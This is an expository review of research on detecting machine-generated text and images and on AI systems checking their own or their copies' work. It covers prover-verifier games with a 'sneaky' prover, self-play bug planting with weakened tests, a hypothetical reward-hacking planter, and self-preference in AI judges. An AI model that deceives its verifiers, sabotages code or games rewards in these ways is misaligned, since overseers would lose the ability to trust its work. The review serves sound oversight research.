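GPT-2 can be used to detect its own output without further training, by calling a text fake if GPT-2 gives it a high enough total probability. In one test of this method, the fakes came from a version of GPT-2 that always chose among its 40 most likely next tokens. The method was right between 83 and 85 percent of the time, while a simple classifier based on how often words and pairs of words occur was right 93 percent of the time. GPT-2's weights should have allowed a much better test, since a single token outside the top 40 would have shown that GPT-2 didn't write the text with that setting.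 The total probability doesn't show whether a text contains such a token.

*Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2020), a survey of the field, points out that nobody had checked whether BERT was the best detector of text written by BERT. Without that test, it's hard to tell from Grover's results whether models have a general advantage in detecting their own output or whether Grover was just good at news.

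The amount of training data may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. The detectors compared with Grover were trained on 5,000 fakes. Jawahar and colleagues found that on short product reviews by GPT-2, RoBERTa needed between 15,000 and 200,000 examples each of human and generated reviews to reach 90 percent accuracy, depending on the method used to choose GPT-2's words. A detector that starts with the generator's weights may need fewer examples because it already represents text in a similar way. With enough examples, a better-designed detector may become more accurate.

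### Detection without any known fakes

A detector that needs no examples would be a purer test of what the weights contribute. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced one based on the observation that a model's own text tends to be at a local peak of probability. If you change a few words of something the model wrote, the model nearly always assigns the new version a lower probability. If you do the same to something a person wrote, the probability may fall or rise, because the person wasn't choosing words by the model's probabilities.

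DetectGPT hides pairs of neighbouring words until about 15 percent of the passage is blank, and a second model, T5, fills in the blanks. It repeats this 100 times to get 100 slightly different versions. The generator then scores the original and all the versions, and the detector computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{\log p(\text{original}) - \text{average } \log p(\text{versions})}{\text{standard deviation of } \log p(\text{versions})}$$

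Suppose a passage has a log probability of −200, and its versions average −215 with a standard deviation of 5. The passage scores 3, which suggests that the generator wrote it. A human passage at −230 whose versions average −231, with the same standard deviation, scores only 0.2. The human passage's lower overall probability doesn't affect its score, so the method can still work on unusual topics that make every version of a passage improbable.

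DetectGPT detected fake news generated by GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of its kind. It worked best when the same model generated and scored the passage, which supports building a detector from the generator's own weights.

But larger generators were not better at detecting their own text. Mitchell and colleagues tested five models on news, encyclopedia paragraphs and stories, and GPT-NeoX, the largest, had the lowest AUC on its own text in all three. The drop was steepest for encyclopedia paragraphs, where the AUC was 0.99 for GPT-2, 0.90 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 0.79 for GPT-NeoX. A larger model generally predicts human text better, so its own writing stands out less from human writing. Solaiman and colleagues describe the limit of this process, in which a generator reproduces human writing exactly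 and nothing in the text can reveal its source. Having that generator's weights would then not help to detect its output.

### Why a small model can be the better judge

A teacher or an editor seldom knows which model wrote a text. A detector can use a different model because modern language models share statistical patterns despite their different designs. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) gives this as the reason for such detectors. One might expect the best substitute to be a large model whose writing resembles that of the unknown model.

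In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023), Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues found the opposite when they applied DetectGPT's test with 23 scoring models to text from 15 generators. The best all-round scorer among fully trained models was OPT-125M, which has only 125 million weights. On text from ChatGPT, it had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.58 for the much larger OPT-6.7B and 0.45 for GPT-J, which is slightly worse than guessing.

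A small model can be the better detector because it has learned only the broad patterns of language. Most machine text follows those patterns closely, so the small model gives high probability to the output of any model its own size or larger. A large model has learned human writing in more detail. It gives human text a higher probability than the small model does, and it gives a lower probability to text from other models, especially smaller ones. The difference in probability between human and machine text, which the test relies on, therefore shrinks or disappears. Models that Mireshghallah and colleagues took from partway through training were also better detectors than the finished versions, although more training makes a model a better writer.

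A model may still be the best detector of its own output. OPT-6.7B detected its own text with an AUC of 0.91, and no other model did as well on that text. On average, OPT-125M's AUC was within 0.07 of each generator's AUC on its own text. Having the generator's weights helps with detection, but improving a model as a generator can make it worse at detecting other models' text.

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Glimpse*, disputed the finding that small models are better. They thought large models had looked bad because researchers lacked full access to the best ones. Companies such as OpenAI released only a few of the probabilities at each step, so Bao and colleagues estimated the rest. They then used Fast-DetectGPT, which skips the rewriting and compares the probability of the actual words with the average probability of the words the scoring model would have expected. The table gives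 AUCs for a mixture of news, stories and medical answers.

| Scoring model | ChatGPT text | GPT-4 text | Claude 3 Opus text | Gemini 1.5 Pro text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Babbage, 1.3B | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| GPT-J and GPT-Neo together | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

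Bao and colleagues concluded that advanced models may be "the best shield against themselves", much as Zellers and colleagues had said of Grover. GPT-4 was the best detector of GPT-4's text, but GPT-3.5 was no better on its own text than Babbage, a model less than a hundredth of its size. GPT-4 also detected Claude 3 Opus's text slightly better than its own, so its success doesn't come mainly from recognising its own writing. Llama 3 did far worse than the older GPT-J and GPT-Neo, although it writes better.

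### Text from newer models

These methods have become less reliable. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, tested eight detectors on several collections of human and machine text. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which compares two models' probabilities, both had AUCs of about 0.91 on a collection with fakes from 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their AUCs fell to 0.47 and 0.46 on another collection, with fakes from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, GPT-OSS and Llama 3 families. The scoring models were two versions of Falcon-7B from 2023, not the generators themselves.

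An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate human text as more likely to be machine-written than machine text. Reversing its verdicts would fix this if it were always wrong in the same direction. But when Tang and colleagues scored each text only by the probability Falcon assigned to it, the AUC was 0.03 for the smaller GPT-OSS model and 0.78 for the larger one. Falcon assigned nearly all of the smaller model's text a lower probability than human writing. Reversing the verdicts would therefore detect the smaller model's text but miss the larger model's.

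Their own method measures how much the earlier part of a passage helps to predict each word. Suppose Falcon gives "late" a probability of 0.05 when given only the word "arrived", but 0.40 after a whole paragraph about a postal strike, making the word eight times as likely. The method compares this gain with the average gain implied by Falcon's predictions at that point, and adds up the differences over the passage. Human texts scored about 0 on average and machine texts about 4.6. On the newer fakes, where the other methods failed, the AUC was 0.94.

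So the evidence was available from Falcon all along, but the earlier method failed to extract it. Skill at writing again mattered little. When Tang and colleagues replaced Falcon with the newer Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC fell to 0.87, even though a version of Llama 3.1 8B had written an eighth of the fakes. Size isn't decisive either. *RepreGuard* (2025), a detector that uses the scoring model's activations instead of its probabilities, worked best with an 8-billion-weight Llama, but a 2.7-billion-weight model was almost as good and beat most of the 7-billion-weight models.

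A generator's own weights can still help detect text from recent models. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that when the generator was available, the best detectors compared its probabilities with those of a second model. The generator assigned high probabilities to its own text and the second model didn't, so the gap between them revealed which texts were generated. Methods that compare a text with resampled alternatives still failed, because the detector had the model but not the user's prompt. If a user asks a model to write like a pirate, "ahoy" is a likely opening, but without the prompt the same model gives it a very low probability.

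In all of these methods, an engineer feeds text to the model, reads off numbers and does the arithmetic outside the model. Asking the model in words whether it wrote the text is a different task.

### Images and video

Many image generators don't supply usable probabilities, but engineers can still use their parts to detect their output. A common design has a *decoder*, which turns a compact code into a picture, and an *encoder*, which turns a picture into a code. *Reconstruction-error* detectors pass a suspect picture through the encoder and back through the decoder, then measure how much it has changed. The decoder can reproduce a picture it made, so that picture comes back almost the same. A photograph loses some of its fine detail, such as individual hairs or distant lettering, because the code can't hold it.

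For example, suppose the encoder and decoder turn three neighbouring pixels with brightness 120, 124 and 119 into 120, 123 and 119. The average change is 0.3, which is suspiciously small. If they turn 120, 140 and 96 into 123, 131 and 108, the average change is 8, and the picture is more likely to be a photograph. A picture of a clear sky would barely change even if it were a photograph, so the detector has to allow for how simple the picture is. A genuine photograph that had already been through the same encoder and decoder could also look fake.

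The method works because the decoder is imperfect. A decoder that could reproduce every photograph exactly would return both real and fake pictures unchanged, leaving no difference to measure. As with DetectGPT, the detector relies on the generator's shortcomings, so improving the generator tends to weaken the detector.

Using a generator to detect its own output also requires the generator itself, or at least its encoder and decoder; another product from the same company is not enough. In *AI Fools Itself*, a report for the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested whether chatbots could recognise videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. They made 20 videos of false news stories and removed Sora's visible logo with a free tool. They then asked each chatbot whether each video was real and, separately, whether it was AI-generated. OpenAI's ChatGPT failed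 to identify the video as AI-generated in 37 of 40 answers, or 92.5 percent. Grok, from xAI, failed in 95 percent and Google's Gemini in 78 percent.

These figures include answers in which the chatbot declined to judge. The test also had no genuine videos, so it doesn't measure how often real videos are wrongly flagged. But ChatGPT sometimes mistook a fake for a real video. For example, it said that a video claiming British phones now come with a preinstalled digital ID did not appear to be AI-generated.

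OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and Sora, but they are different models. The test didn't give ChatGPT access to Sora's weights, so ChatGPT had no more information to work with than Grok did. An OpenAI spokesman told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT mentioned this limitation in only 2.5 percent of the tests.

Gemini did much better with pictures from Google's own image generator, Nano Banana Pro. It recognised all five that NewsGuard tried, even without their visible watermarks. Google puts an invisible mark called SynthID in these pictures, and the Gemini app has a tool that looks for it. Gemini could therefore recognise them without being good at telling real pictures from fake ones.

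## Training detectors on fakes made for the purpose

A detector can learn from labelled examples of a generator's output without access to the generator's weights, much as pupils in Canton learned from bad dollars. As in Karbasi and colleagues' theorem, the detector needs fakes to learn from but doesn't have to produce them.

### Generative adversarial networks

The best-known method of training a forger and a detector together is meant to improve the forger. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) paired two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into an item, such as a picture of a face. The *discriminator*, a detector trained against that particular generator, is given genuine and generated items and estimates the probability D(x) that an item x is genuine. Training alternates between small adjustments that make the discriminator's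 estimates more accurate and small adjustments that make the generator's fakes look more genuine to the discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

The discriminator's training raises the following quantity, and the generator's training lowers it:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{real}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{gen}}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

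Here p_real(x) is the probability that the genuine source produces x, and p_gen(x) is the probability that the generator does. The first term is an average over genuine items and is highest when D gives them probabilities near 1. The second is an average over fakes and is highest when D gives them probabilities near 0. For a single item, the discriminator's answer affects only p_real log D + p_gen log(1 − D). Setting the derivative to zero gives the best possible answer:

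$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{real}(x)}{p_{real}(x) + p_{gen}(x)}$$

The discriminator therefore learns the comparison of likelihoods that a judge needs, without having to work out either probability separately.

Suppose genuine coins vary in weight because of wear, and a forger's first coins are too often light. The table shows D* for the forger's first coins and for the later, better ones.

| Coin | Genuine coins | Early forgeries | D* (early) | Later forgeries | D* (later) |
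|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10% | 40% | 0.20 | 20% | 0.33 |
| Medium | 60% | 50% | 0.55 | 60% | 0.50 |
| Heavy | 30% | 10% | 0.75 | 20% | 0.60 |

In an even mix of genuine coins and early forgeries, one light coin in five is genuine, so D* for a light coin is 0.20. The best possible discriminator has an AUC of 0.70 against the early forgeries but 0.58 against the later ones. If the forger then matches the genuine weights exactly, p_real equals p_gen and D* is 0.5 for every coin, so the AUC is also 0.5.

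Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training ends at this point if both networks have unlimited capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. The generator then makes perfect forgeries, and the discriminator can't distinguish them from real examples. Its final score is −log 4, or about −1.39, which it could have got at the start by answering 1/2 for every input. It can no longer catch even the early forgeries, because it no longer treats a coin's low weight as evidence of forgery.

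Real networks don't match the proof exactly, because training adjusts a network's weights, whereas the proof assumes that it can adjust the function itself, as *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) acknowledges. The alternating updates can also be unstable, and Tewari describes *mode collapse*, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of item. But *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) proves that even without unlimited capacity, a mixture of finitely many generators can leave a whole class of discriminators with no strategy much better than guessing.

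Producing and detecting improve together for a while in this contest, but each skill belongs to a separate network with its own weights, so the joint progress isn't transfer within one system. The discriminator benefits from the generator only by receiving harder fakes. The generator gets more useful information, because the training procedure calculates how each small change to a fake would affect the discriminator's output.

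### Fakes from unfamiliar generators

A detector trained on one forger's work can do worse than chance against another's. Suppose a detector trained on the early forgeries in the table flags every light coin. A second forger makes 40 percent medium coins and 60 percent heavy ones. The detector catches none of these, and it still flags the 10 percent of genuine coins that are light. On an even mix of genuine and forged coins, it is right 45 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

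Something similar happens with pictures. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), a benchmark of machine-made scientific figures, a detector called Effort that was trained on figures from Google's Nano Banana scored 97.57 percent on Nano Banana's figures and 28.40 percent on figures made with GPT. Training it on several generators raised its average score to 95.58 percent, but only on the generators used in training.

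Some detectors are even narrower. In results collected in *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026), Freq-spec, a detector from 2020, scored 99.9 percent on pictures from the generator CycleGAN and 99.7 percent on pictures from StarGAN, but between 48 and 52 percent on the other 17 test sets. It evidently relied on a trace that those two generators leave and most others don't.

Newer detectors work on a wider range of generators but are still less accurate on the latest ones. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports tests on 33 generators that the researchers had excluded from their training data. A detector called FOX was right 99.7 percent of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 76.3 percent on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 72.9 percent on GPT-Image-1.5. None of the other detectors exceeded 78 percent on either OpenAI model. FOX had not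 trained on any of these generators, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the drop. Presumably the training images resembled Stable Diffusion's more than OpenAI's.

An older experiment on text shows how much resemblance matters. In *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had 13 language models continue the openings of 5,000 news articles. They trained a detector on each model's output, and others on mixtures. The table gives the percentage of passages the detectors classified correctly. Half the passages were written by humans and half by machines.

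| Training fakes | Average, 13 models | On GPT-3 text | On GPT-4 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models | 88.0 | 87.0 | 88.2 |
| All except GPT-4 and the larger LLaMA | 88.6 | 87.2 | 84.6 |
| All except GPT-3 and GPT-4 | 79.5 | 52.3 | 42.7 |
| One model per detector, then a majority vote | 81.1 | 52.9 | 50.6 |

Leaving GPT-4 out of the training data made little difference as long as the data included GPT-3, which comes from the same company. When both were left out, accuracy on GPT-4's text fell below chance, even though the detector had trained on 11 other models. The vote failed because few of the 13 separate detectors could recognise GPT-4's writing, and the rest outvoted them. Pu and colleagues also found that detectors generalised better from a medium-sized model to its larger relative than the other way round. They suspect that the medium model makes mistakes similar to the larger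 one's, but a wider range of them.

Adding more fakes of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, attribute much of it to training sets that cover too little of what a generator can produce. Their method changes a generator's internal representations, using the detector's output to steer the generator towards realistic pictures that are hard for the detector to classify. Training on these pictures improved detection of pictures from unfamiliar generators. The method resembles a generative adversarial network, but its purpose is to improve the detector rather than the generator.

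Detectors can achieve good average results across many generators. *GenShield* (2026), for example, reports 94.93 percent on a benchmark that includes both adversarial networks and diffusion models. But that benchmark dates from 2023, so the score is weak evidence of performance on the newest generators.

The third premise of the argument for "yes" is that the fakes a detector meets resemble those it would make itself. These results bear on that premise because an AI system that practises on its own fakes is like a detector trained on one generator. It may be good at detecting fakes made by its own copies and close relatives, but there is no reason to expect it to do as well against a forger who uses different methods.

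According to *Synthetic images aid the recognition of human-made art forgeries* (2023), training a detector on machine-made pictures can help it recognise even forgeries made by people. This could be useful because known forgeries of any one painter are scarce. The image generator supplies training material and doesn't have to be able to recognise a forged painting itself.

### Planting bugs to train a critic

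Whoever runs a generator knows that its output is fake, so the output is already labeled. Ordinary errors in code have no label until somebody finds them, but a planted error is labeled from the start because the person who planted it knows exactly where it is.

OpenAI used planted errors to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that reviews code (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The company paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. It also asked them to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings and used its predictions as the reward in training CriticGPT.

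CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, although those contractors reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per review. A model without this training would have needed about 30 times as much compute in its original training to do as well, according to a rough extrapolation. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to people's 63 percent of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made unprompted. But CriticGPT's critiques also included more trivial complaints and reported more bugs that didn't exist.

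Critics trained only on code without planted bugs did far worse on both planted and natural bugs, at least in automated evaluations. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters agree less about which critique is better when they haven't been told where the bug is, which makes the reward less reliable. If so, planting bugs helped mainly because raters then knew what a good critique should mention. The contractors supplied all the skill at planting bugs, since CriticGPT never planted any.

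The planted bugs CriticGPT was trained on were more severe than natural ones and harder for people to spot, and it learned not to mention kinds of error that were rare among them. Even so, it found natural bugs better than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. The critics were less useful on difficult competition problems, where an early version did not significantly help people choose between a correct and an incorrect program.

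### A model that learns to mislead

McAleese and colleagues suggested training a model to plant the errors instead of paying people to do it. Another OpenAI team, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), did something close to this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions in one of two roles. It earned a reward for convincing solutions, which had to be correct in the "helpful" role and incorrect in the "sneaky" role. A smaller model, the verifier, rated how convincing each solution was.

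In each round of training, the verifier first learned from a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions by provers from earlier rounds, and then the prover learned to persuade this new verifier. The verifier restarted from the same weights every round, with the same number of solutions and the same amount of training. Only the mixture of solutions changed, so any improvement had to come from better examples.

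The verifier did improve. The researchers tested it by training new provers solely to fool it, using three reward schemes. When the verifier was trained with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps once the first round was over. With a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until round 4. The sneaky solutions also became subtler. Early ones often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might have a single wrong step, such as an equation that didn't match the wording of the problem.

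Harder fakes are not automatically better training material, though. Under a different reward scheme, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed did not rise consistently from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues think the helpful and sneaky roles had developed recognisable styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. A detector trained on fakes like these learns to recognise the forger's style without learning anything about the flaw.

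A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, which is the result most relevant to AI systems that check their own copies. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poorly chosen training settings, but they suspect that a prover very similar to the verifier can more easily simulate its mistakes. If they are right, similarity helps the forger at least as much as the detector, because a copy can predict where its twin is likely to look and what it is likely to miss there.

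The prover trained to satisfy a verifier solved fewer problems than a prover trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this loss in a later version of the game by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check.

### One model that plants and repairs bugs

In all these methods, the fakes are made by people or by a different model from the detector. The experiments that come closest to testing whether skill at making fakes helps the same model detect them are *self-play* experiments in software, where a model plants a bug in working code and then tries to repair it.

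Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, did this with a 32-billion-weight model. In one role, the model breaks a program, usually by deleting code or undoing an old fix, and weakens the tests so that they no longer reveal the damage. In the other, it receives the broken program along with the tests it needs to pass, and attempts a repair. If a share s of its attempts succeed, the planted bug earns

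$$r = 1 - 1.8s$$

or −0.8 if all the attempts succeed or all fail. A bug that one attempt in eight repairs therefore earns about 0.78, and one that half of them repair earns 0.10. The reward favours bugs that are hard but still possible to fix.

After the model trained at both planting and repairing bugs, the share of problems it solved rose by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points on two benchmarks of real software issues. Wei and colleagues then trained the roles separately. A model that only repaired bugs from earlier self-play improved less than one that did both, and a model that only planted bugs got worse at repair.

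That is evidence against transfer, but it has two weaknesses. Deleting a file is crude sabotage, and practice at it may teach little about subtle flaws. The evaluation also measured repair rather than detection. The model knew that something was wrong and had tests describing the correct behaviour, so it never had to decide whether a program was sound. It therefore had no opportunity to raise false alarms, and d′ can't be calculated without a false-alarm rate.

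Two differences in training could explain why the model trained in both roles did better than the repair-only model. It practiced planting bugs, which Wei and colleagues think involves substantial learning, since the model has to work out what the tests cover and how to break the program in a meaningful way. It also received a stream of new bugs suited to its current ability, while the repair-only model worked through a fixed collection.

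*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations more clearly. The researchers trained a 7-billion-weight model to plant and repair bugs in short programs, then tested it on 127 programming tasks with bugs from four sources. The model saw the results of failed tests before each repair. Its repairs of realistic bugs improved at first but got worse as training continued, especially for bugs that people had helped create. The model had shifted towards planting difficult but unrealistic bugs, and it was learning to repair those.

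To prevent this, the researchers collected 900 reference bugs from the same four kinds of source, using different tasks. They mixed these into the fixer's training and rewarded the planter for making bugs that resembled them. The table shows the percentage of bugs repaired after each kind of training. The row for writing correct code comes from a separate comparison, and its average is the mean of the four sources.

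| Training | Planted by people | AI errors edited by people | Errors by Qwen 7B | Errors by GPT-OSS 20B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 25.8 |
| Writing correct code | 55.8 | 30.8 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 24.0 |
| Self-play | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
| Self-play with reference bugs | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

The second row directly tests transfer from honest production. Training raised the model's success rate at writing programs from 21.7 to 31.8 percent, but its repairs got slightly worse. Evidently, getting better at writing correct code doesn't make a model better at repairing faulty code.

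For dishonest production, the most informative comparison is between one model that both plants and repairs bugs and two separate models that each do one job. If planting bugs taught a model how to repair them, the shared model should do clearly better, because the separate fixer never learns from planting. With reference bugs, the shared model repaired 35.5 percent of bugs and the separate fixer 34.8 percent. Without them, the figures were 20.9 and 19.6 percent. Ordinary self-play scored lower here than in the main results, so these figures are best compared only with each other. Each figure comes from 508 repairs, so luck alone could shift it by about two points. Choi and colleagues made this comparison to test whether sharing weights caused the drift, and found that it didn't. The comparison also suggests that nearly all of the benefit came from having suitable bugs to practise on, whichever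 model had planted them.

In the more recent *SWE-growth* (2026), the planter and the fixer start as copies of the same model but then train separately, each with its own reward. The planter first learns from examples built around tasks that the fixer failed. This makes sense if a planter is valuable for the exercises it gives the fixer.

A planter can also become more successful without teaching the fixer anything. Wei and colleagues describe a theoretical strategy in which the planter adds a routine that fails at random about four times in five, then scrambles the rest of the program so thoroughly that nobody can find the routine. The planter would earn close to the maximum reward indefinitely. Less drastically, it could keep hiding one type of bug in increasingly confusing code. They therefore recommend basing planted bugs on real programs and stopping self-play before the planter settles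 on such a strategy.

None of these experiments trained a model only to produce deceptive artifacts and then measured how well it told them from genuine ones. A direct test could start with three copies of one model. The first would learn to plant flaws that a fixed judge misses. The second would study labeled examples of the same flaws without planting any. The third would train for the same amount on writing sound code. All three would then review a mix of sound programs and programs sabotaged by someone else, with no failing tests to help them. If the first copy had a higher d′ than the third, learning to deceive would have improved detection. If it also had a higher d′ than the second, planting the flaws would have improved detection more than studying them did.

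## Recognising one's own work, and favouring it

The last premise of the argument for "yes" is that the detector reports what it finds. A model's stated opinion of a text may also depend on who wrote it. Familiarity with its own writing could improve the model's judgment or distort it.

### Recognising a text is different from detecting deception

Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own output from that of others. Self-preference is its tendency to rate its own output higher than the quality warrants. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) use both terms in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* without assuming that a model has any notion of itself. A model can also favour its own text without recognising it. For example, a model that writes short sentences and rates short sentences highly will rate its own work highly.

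In a test of self-recognition, the right answer depends only on who wrote the text. This skill can expose a false claim of authorship, so Claude could catch a student who hands in an essay that Claude wrote. But if Claude recognises a sabotaged payment routine as its own code, it learns only that a copy of Claude wrote it. That doesn't reveal the sabotage, because copies also write a great deal of sound code.

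### Studies that seemed to disagree

Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They showed each model two summaries of the same article, one its own, and asked which it had written. In a separate test, they asked which was better. GPT-4 recognised its own summary 73.5 percent of the time when the other was by a person or one of the other two models. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were right more than 90 percent of the time.

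The models that recognised their own summaries best also preferred them most, and the relationship was nearly linear. To test whether recognition causes preference, Panickssery and colleagues labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of two collections of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary carried their own label. The swap made no clear difference on the other collection or for Llama 2. Reversing the order of the summaries also changed GPT-4's preference in 25 percent of cases and Llama 2's in 89 percent, so the researchers averaged over both orders.

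A few months later, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, reached a different conclusion. They asked ten models to write "security questions", like those a bank uses to identify a customer, whose answers would help each model recognise itself. All ten answered the questions without knowing their purpose. Each model then had to pick its own answer out of two, three or five.

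When asked which answer was its own, Claude 3 Opus chose its own over GPT-3.5's about 88 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30 percent of the time, so it could tell the answers apart but usually claimed the wrong one. Weaker models generally claimed stronger models' answers, and the pattern stayed much the same when the researchers asked which answer the models preferred. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the models were picking the "best" answer, whoever had written it. Accuracy exceeded 90 percent on some questions, but often because a model had refused to answer or used unusual formatting.

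*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported the most negative result. Ten newer models wrote 100 texts each, and every model then judged whether it had written each of the 1,000 texts, shown one at a time. The models were right 82.1 percent of the time on 100-word texts and 72.3 percent on 500-word texts. A model that always answered "no" would have scored 90 percent.

That comparison may understate how well the models recognise their own work. Suppose a model claims half of its own 100 texts and a fifth of the other 900. It is right about 770 of the 1,000, while a model that always answers "no" is right about 900. Yet the first model has a d′ of 0.84, and the second has a d′ of 0.

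A second task gives stronger evidence of failure. Bai and colleagues gave each model a list of all ten and asked which had written each text. The answers were right about 10 or 11 percent of the time, no better than guessing. On the longer texts, only four of the ten models ever named themselves. GPT and Claude models received 97.7 percent of the guesses, although they had written 40 percent of the texts. In their written reasoning, models often linked good writing with these two families.

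Some of the reasoning had little to do with the text. In one case, GPT-5 leaned towards denying authorship because claiming it without certainty "isn't a good idea". In another, it ruled out GPT-5, reasoning that GPT-5 had not yet been released. Such answers are better evidence of when a model will claim a text than of what it can distinguish.

### How the question is put

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement to how researchers ask the question. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code, showing the texts either in pairs or one at a time. To compare writers, they used ratings from Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes for the better of two answers.

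A model can do well in one format and badly in the other. The table gives each model's estimated accuracy against a writer with the same Arena rating. Guessing would score 50 percent in both columns.

| Model | Two texts, one its own | One text at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 62% |
| Kimi K2 | 56% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 60% |
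| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44% | 46% |

The other writer's strength also affects accuracy. When models had to pick their own text from a pair, they were right about 60 percent of the time on average if the other writer had the same rating. Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points for every 100 points the other writer was rated higher, and rose by the same amount for every 100 points lower. This implies about 90 percent accuracy against a writer rated 200 points lower and 30 percent against one rated 200 points higher. Models also picked much the same texts when asked which was better. St. Amand and colleagues use the term "quality heuristic" for a model picking whichever text seems better to it as its own.

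This explains most of the earlier results. GPT-4 did well in 2024 because it chose between its own text and one by a weaker model or a human. All three models preferred their own summaries to these alternatives. Davidson and colleagues also tested weaker models against stronger ones, and the weaker models scored below chance. Bai and colleagues showed one text at a time, so the model had nothing to compare it with, and in one task they asked the model to choose among ten names.

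The quality heuristic doesn't explain everything. At equal ratings, 21 of 23 models scored above 50 percent on pairs, 17 of them by a margin unlikely to be chance. St. Amand and colleagues take this as evidence that some models can recognise their own text. However, Arena ratings reflect people's preferences. A model whose preferences differ from people's and happen to match its own style would judge its text better than an equally rated rival's and claim it for that reason. The study also did not control for text length, which could reveal the source of some texts.

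They also trained three models to recognise their own text and then asked them about quality. After training, the models favoured their own text more often, by a median of 25 percentage points when judging pairs of texts and 7 points when judging single texts. This fits the idea that recognition leads to preference. But the recognition and quality questions had almost the same wording and the same one-digit answers, so the models may partly have been repeating the answer they had learned.

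A further test makes habit a less likely explanation. The trained models ranked answers to 805 instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which models judge other models. Training on pairs of conversational texts led GPT-OSS 20B to rank its own answers 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen 3.0 30B 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in five of seven versions of the training. When the researchers trained GPT-OSS to identify Qwen's text as its own, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher, so its preference followed the text it had learned to identify as its own. The effect was weaker when the training was less similar to the ranking task, and the researchers did not check whether the rankings became less accurate.

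### A detector that thinks good means mine

Suppose a detector has to tell its own work from imitations, as a bank has to identify its own certificates, and it claims whatever looks best. Assume that the quality of its work follows a bell curve, and that the forger's does too, with the same spread. If the forger's average is one standard deviation lower, the detector picks its own work from a pair 76 percent of the time. That falls to 50 percent if the averages are equal and to 24 percent, much worse than guessing, if the forger's average is one standard deviation higher. These figures are also the detector's AUC.

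A detector like this would pass a test that used clumsy imitations and then accept skilled ones. It also fails at the opposite job of finding text that its copies wrote and people passed off as human. It would accuse the best student writers of using AI and clear students who handed in the model's weaker essays.

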